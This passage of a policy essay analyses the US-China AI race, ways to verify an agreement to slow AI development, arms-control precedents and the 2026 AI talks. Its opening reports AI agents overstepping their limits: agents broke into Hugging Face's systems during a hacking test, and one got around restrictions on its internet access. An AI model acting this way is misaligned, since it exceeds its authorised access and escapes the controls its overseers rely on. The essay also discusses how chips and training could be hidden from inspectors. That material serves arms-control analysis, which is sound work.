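OpenAI's behaviour fits the models less well. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it halted more work after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

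A company in a fierce race can therefore stop, at least for a while. That counts against the strongest claim about racing, that competition leaves a developer no choice. In the games, by contrast, no team held back a finished system.

But OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to stop. An attack on another company can bring lawsuits, investigations and a loss of customers, which mostly hurt the company whose agents did it. Tan's cancellation applies only to harm that a developer can't avoid by waiting. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a developer that bears the risk of cutting corners itself, which seems to describe OpenAI's situation better. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, even if nobody is worried about catastrophe.

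The August pause also lasted only two weeks, a small delay for a company that expects the race to take years. We don't know whether OpenAI would have paused if it had believed that two weeks could decide who dominated the world, or if its competitors had been just as likely to cause the danger.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is unlikely to change this. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the audits to reduce the danger somewhat without slowing the race, because each company would still gain as much by going faster.

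### Which rivalry does the damage?

Most arguments for racing concern the American lead over China, but an American company usually has a closer competitor at home. If the best American model is seven months ahead of the best Chinese one and one month ahead of the second-best American one, its developer's lead is only one month. Stricter export controls could add a year to the national lead without giving the company any more time for safety.

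The United States' lead would allow more time for safety work only if American companies slowed down together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams into joint projects, which would leave fewer competitors and give them less reason to care who won. A single national project would do this within the United States, but it would also concentrate power and might make China's government more afraid of losing.

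Some evidence that people cite for the effects of the US–China race is really about companies. Tan mentions that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, in May 2024 after its two leaders resigned. But the safety researchers who left leading companies that year complained that commercial deadlines were taking priority, and those deadlines would exist even if China stopped its AI research.

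Rivalry between states has a clearer effect on regulation. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told the White House that the American lead was narrowing and asked for fewer rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Trump's action plan called for lighter regulation but also told government agencies to prioritise research on understanding and controlling AI.

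Sullivan sees no conflict between safety and trying hard to win. He told TIME that the purpose of winning is to have AI that works for people rather than against them, which requires safety. That aim is sensible for a government, but it doesn't remove the pressure on a company whose competitor is a few weeks behind.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies Tan's argument to Washington and Beijing, saying that both know the technology is unsafe but fear each other more. This was probably not true of Washington, at least in 2025. Dean Ball, who helped write the action plan, told TIME that most people in the administration probably thought talk of an intelligence explosion was overblown. Officials who neglect safety because they doubt the danger are easier to help than those who feel trapped, since better evidence could still change their minds.

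## Could the rivals agree to slow down, and check that the other did?

A government that fears its rival more than the technology won't slow down just because the rival promises to. It would want to inspect the rival's laboratories, and it would have to let the rival inspect its own in return.

### What an agreement would have to check

Countries that agreed not to build superintelligence would need to know where each other's large clusters of AI chips are, how much training those clusters do, and what the training is for.

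Counting clusters isn't enough, and limiting their size would do little to stop a cheat who is willing to wait, because a small cluster can do the work of a large one if it runs for longer. A 2025 California law, for example, has special rules for developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, so 100,000 of these chips would reach that threshold in 29 days, and 10,000 would take almost ten months.

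The hardest thing to check is what a data centre's computers are being used for. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit large-scale training but allow inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. But once AI can do AI research, inference may be the dangerous part. A data centre where a million copies of a model serve customers looks much like one where they design the next model. Zuckerberg's idea of reserving most computing power for customers would be hard to check for the same reason.

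### Ways to look

| Means | What it would detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Declared chips that have gone missing | Chips that smugglers moved or a country made in secret |
| Inspection of data centres | Extra chips or forbidden connections at a known site | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Power and network signatures | Large hidden sites, and the rhythm of a big training run | Small sites, and the purpose of the work |
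| On-chip reporting | How long and how hard each chip works | Older chips, and chips whose owners have tampered with them |
| Whistle-blowers | The purpose of a project, and deliberate deception | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened |

A registry could begin at the factory, where officials would record each chip's serial number. Inspectors could later ask owners to produce a random sample of their chips. If 1 percent of a country's declared chips had vanished, a check of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. But sampling can't find chips that were never registered. The CNAS researchers think smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If those were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in three weeks.

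A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, so satellites and electricity records would probably reveal it. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. An operator could hide the pattern with batteries or useless calculations, but not the total amount of electricity used.

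On-chip reporting would give more detail if both governments trusted the chips. Chinese regulators, who were already suspicious of the H20, would be unlikely to welcome American chips designed to report on their users. The two countries might have to design the reporting system together.

It is much easier to show that chips are idle than to show what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that AI chips can't run without racks, cooling and network equipment, so a country could prove its chips are idle by stacking them on a table. Under the draft treaty, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. This is probably the most reliable check, but it also requires the largest sacrifice, because the country loses every legitimate use of those chips.

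### Telling training from ordinary use

The draft treaty's inspectors could limit how fast chips exchange data. A group of chips can answer users' questions without much contact with other groups, but groups that train a model together have to keep sharing updates.

If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, each group has to send two terabytes after every training step. That takes 40 seconds over a link that carries 400 gigabits a second, and almost four and a half hours over a link that carries one gigabit a second. Training takes many thousands of steps, so it would take years over the slower link.

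Unfortunately, engineers are learning to train models with less communication between chips. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method that let groups of chips communicate 500 times less than usual in small experiments. If it worked as well for the trillion-weight model, the slow link would add only about 32 seconds per step. Developers also increasingly train models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successes. Most of that computing is inference, so an inspector who watched only the network would mistake it for ordinary use of a model.

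Scher and Thiergart also consider a registry of training transcripts. The operator would keep the data, the settings and regular copies of the model's weights, so that someone else could repeat part of the training and check whether the result matched. A simpler registry would record only the kind and size of each job, but an operator could probably fake it because nobody would rerun the work.

The transcripts would also be valuable to spies, because they contain everything needed to reproduce the model. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman discuss this problem using work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think it is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspectors could work inside a sealed facility and report only whether the results matched, but both countries would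 have to trust the facility.

### Would the project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman think this conflict is manageable for superintelligence, though not for AI in general. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control works best when a technology isn't part of everyday life and inspectors can easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. AI in general meets neither condition. But a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it doesn't exist. States could protect most of their secrets by keeping the chips that run military AI away from the training clusters.

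This was a reasonable description of 2024, but Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make control harder. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest how soon this could happen. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a result that takes 100,000 chips running for a month today would take about 11,000 chips two years from now and 1,200 four years from now. Those 1,200 chips would use less than two megawatts, no more than a large hospital.

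The objection is weaker if superintelligence needs far more computing than today's models. If it needs 1,000 times as much as a country could hide, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the gap would close in a little over six years. It might take longer if the agreement also stopped the large experiments researchers use to test new algorithms. An agreement based on counting chips could therefore work for some years, but its limits would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to visit more and more ordinary businesses.

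Katzke and Futerman expect imperfect monitoring to be enough in a trust dilemma, but that depends on how long cheating takes. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project, they have a 92 percent chance of finding one that lasts two years, but only a 27 percent chance of finding one that lasts three months. Imperfect inspection would therefore be much more useful before an intelligence explosion than during one.

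### A treaty on missiles and a treaty on germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is an example of verification that worked. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 by mid-1991. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. The factory still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, that resembled the banned SS-20, so the inspectors X-rayed a section of the containers leaving the gate. They could tell which missile was inside without learning much else about it.

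Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but failed to provide for inspections. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in laboratories disguised as civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

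Today's largest AI clusters are more like the missile factory. They are few, huge and easy to watch, so a check designed to establish only one fact, as the X-rays were, would work well for them. But an operator can restart idle chips within hours, which is impossible with a missile that has been cut up. Cheating could also bring a much larger advantage than in the 1980s, as Aschenbrenner warned.

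AI research is more like biology, where the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, because a single cluster can train a medical model or a model that brings superintelligence closer. The necessary equipment will also become easier to hide as algorithms improve. The Soviet case suggests that whistle-blowers are valuable but may take 15 years to appear, which would be far too late in an AI race.

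### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described them as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had held one with China in Geneva in May 2024.

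On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government confirmed both the next day but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise nearly identical. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had defined an incident, and that it was unclear what they would have to tell each other. It also isn't obvious whom to call, because most governments have no AI department, as the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

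On 2 and 3 November, US and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the AI dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command". But he warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

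Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for coordination against safety risks from AI and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These rules differ because under the second, AI could choose targets on its own once a person had started the operation.

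The understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting.

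Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He will probably meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December (Dnews, *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*).

None of this limits the development of AI. Neither country has agreed to train smaller models, use fewer chips, slow its research or admit inspectors. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

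### Calls to slow down, and the answers

Some people in the AI industry want their governments to go much further. In July 2026 some of them issued a call to slow down, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei followed with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

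Evaluators inside a company could learn what its training was for, which can't be determined from its electricity use. But they would reassure the Chinese government only if Chinese experts trusted them, and Chinese laboratories would have to accept similar evaluation.

Trump initially opposed a slowdown. He asked American companies not to slow down, and before Xi's visit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. During the visit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

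Xi sounded more sympathetic. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* contrasts his emphasis on oversight with Washington's emphasis on its lead. But keeping AI under human control doesn't necessarily mean developing it more slowly, and ABP Live reports that both presidents resisted the industry's calls to slow down. Trump may therefore have described China's position on speed fairly accurately.

Trump's tone had softened a little by November. At the Shenzhen summit he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he would accept reasonable regulation, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Shared safety tests might meet that condition, but a serious limit on training probably would not, because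 investors have valued AI companies on the assumption that their models will keep improving.

A few American politicians want much more. After Wang's essay appeared, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. An American ban without a Chinese one would be the unilateral restraint that advocates of racing fear most, but it would also remove one of China's reasons to hurry.

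### Do talks give cover to a side that keeps racing?

One side could use talks as cover to get ahead only if the other slowed down because of them, and so far neither has. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China objected and is still building its own chip industry. After the meeting, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

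A pause would be dangerous if the rivals couldn't check it. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries promise to stop for a year, but China secretly continues at half speed. After a year China has made six months of progress and cut the American lead to one month. If inspectors discover the cheating after three months, China has gained only six weeks, and the United States can resume work. Bad verification would be worse than none if it persuaded a government to accept a long pause it would otherwise have refused.

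The incident channel has a different weakness, since a government whose hackers had been caught could use it to blame a runaway AI agent. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would reassure the other if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure by accident. A telephone call might prevent a war in that case. But the other side would need to see the agent's records to tell an accident from an excuse, and nothing the two governments have published gives it the right to see them.
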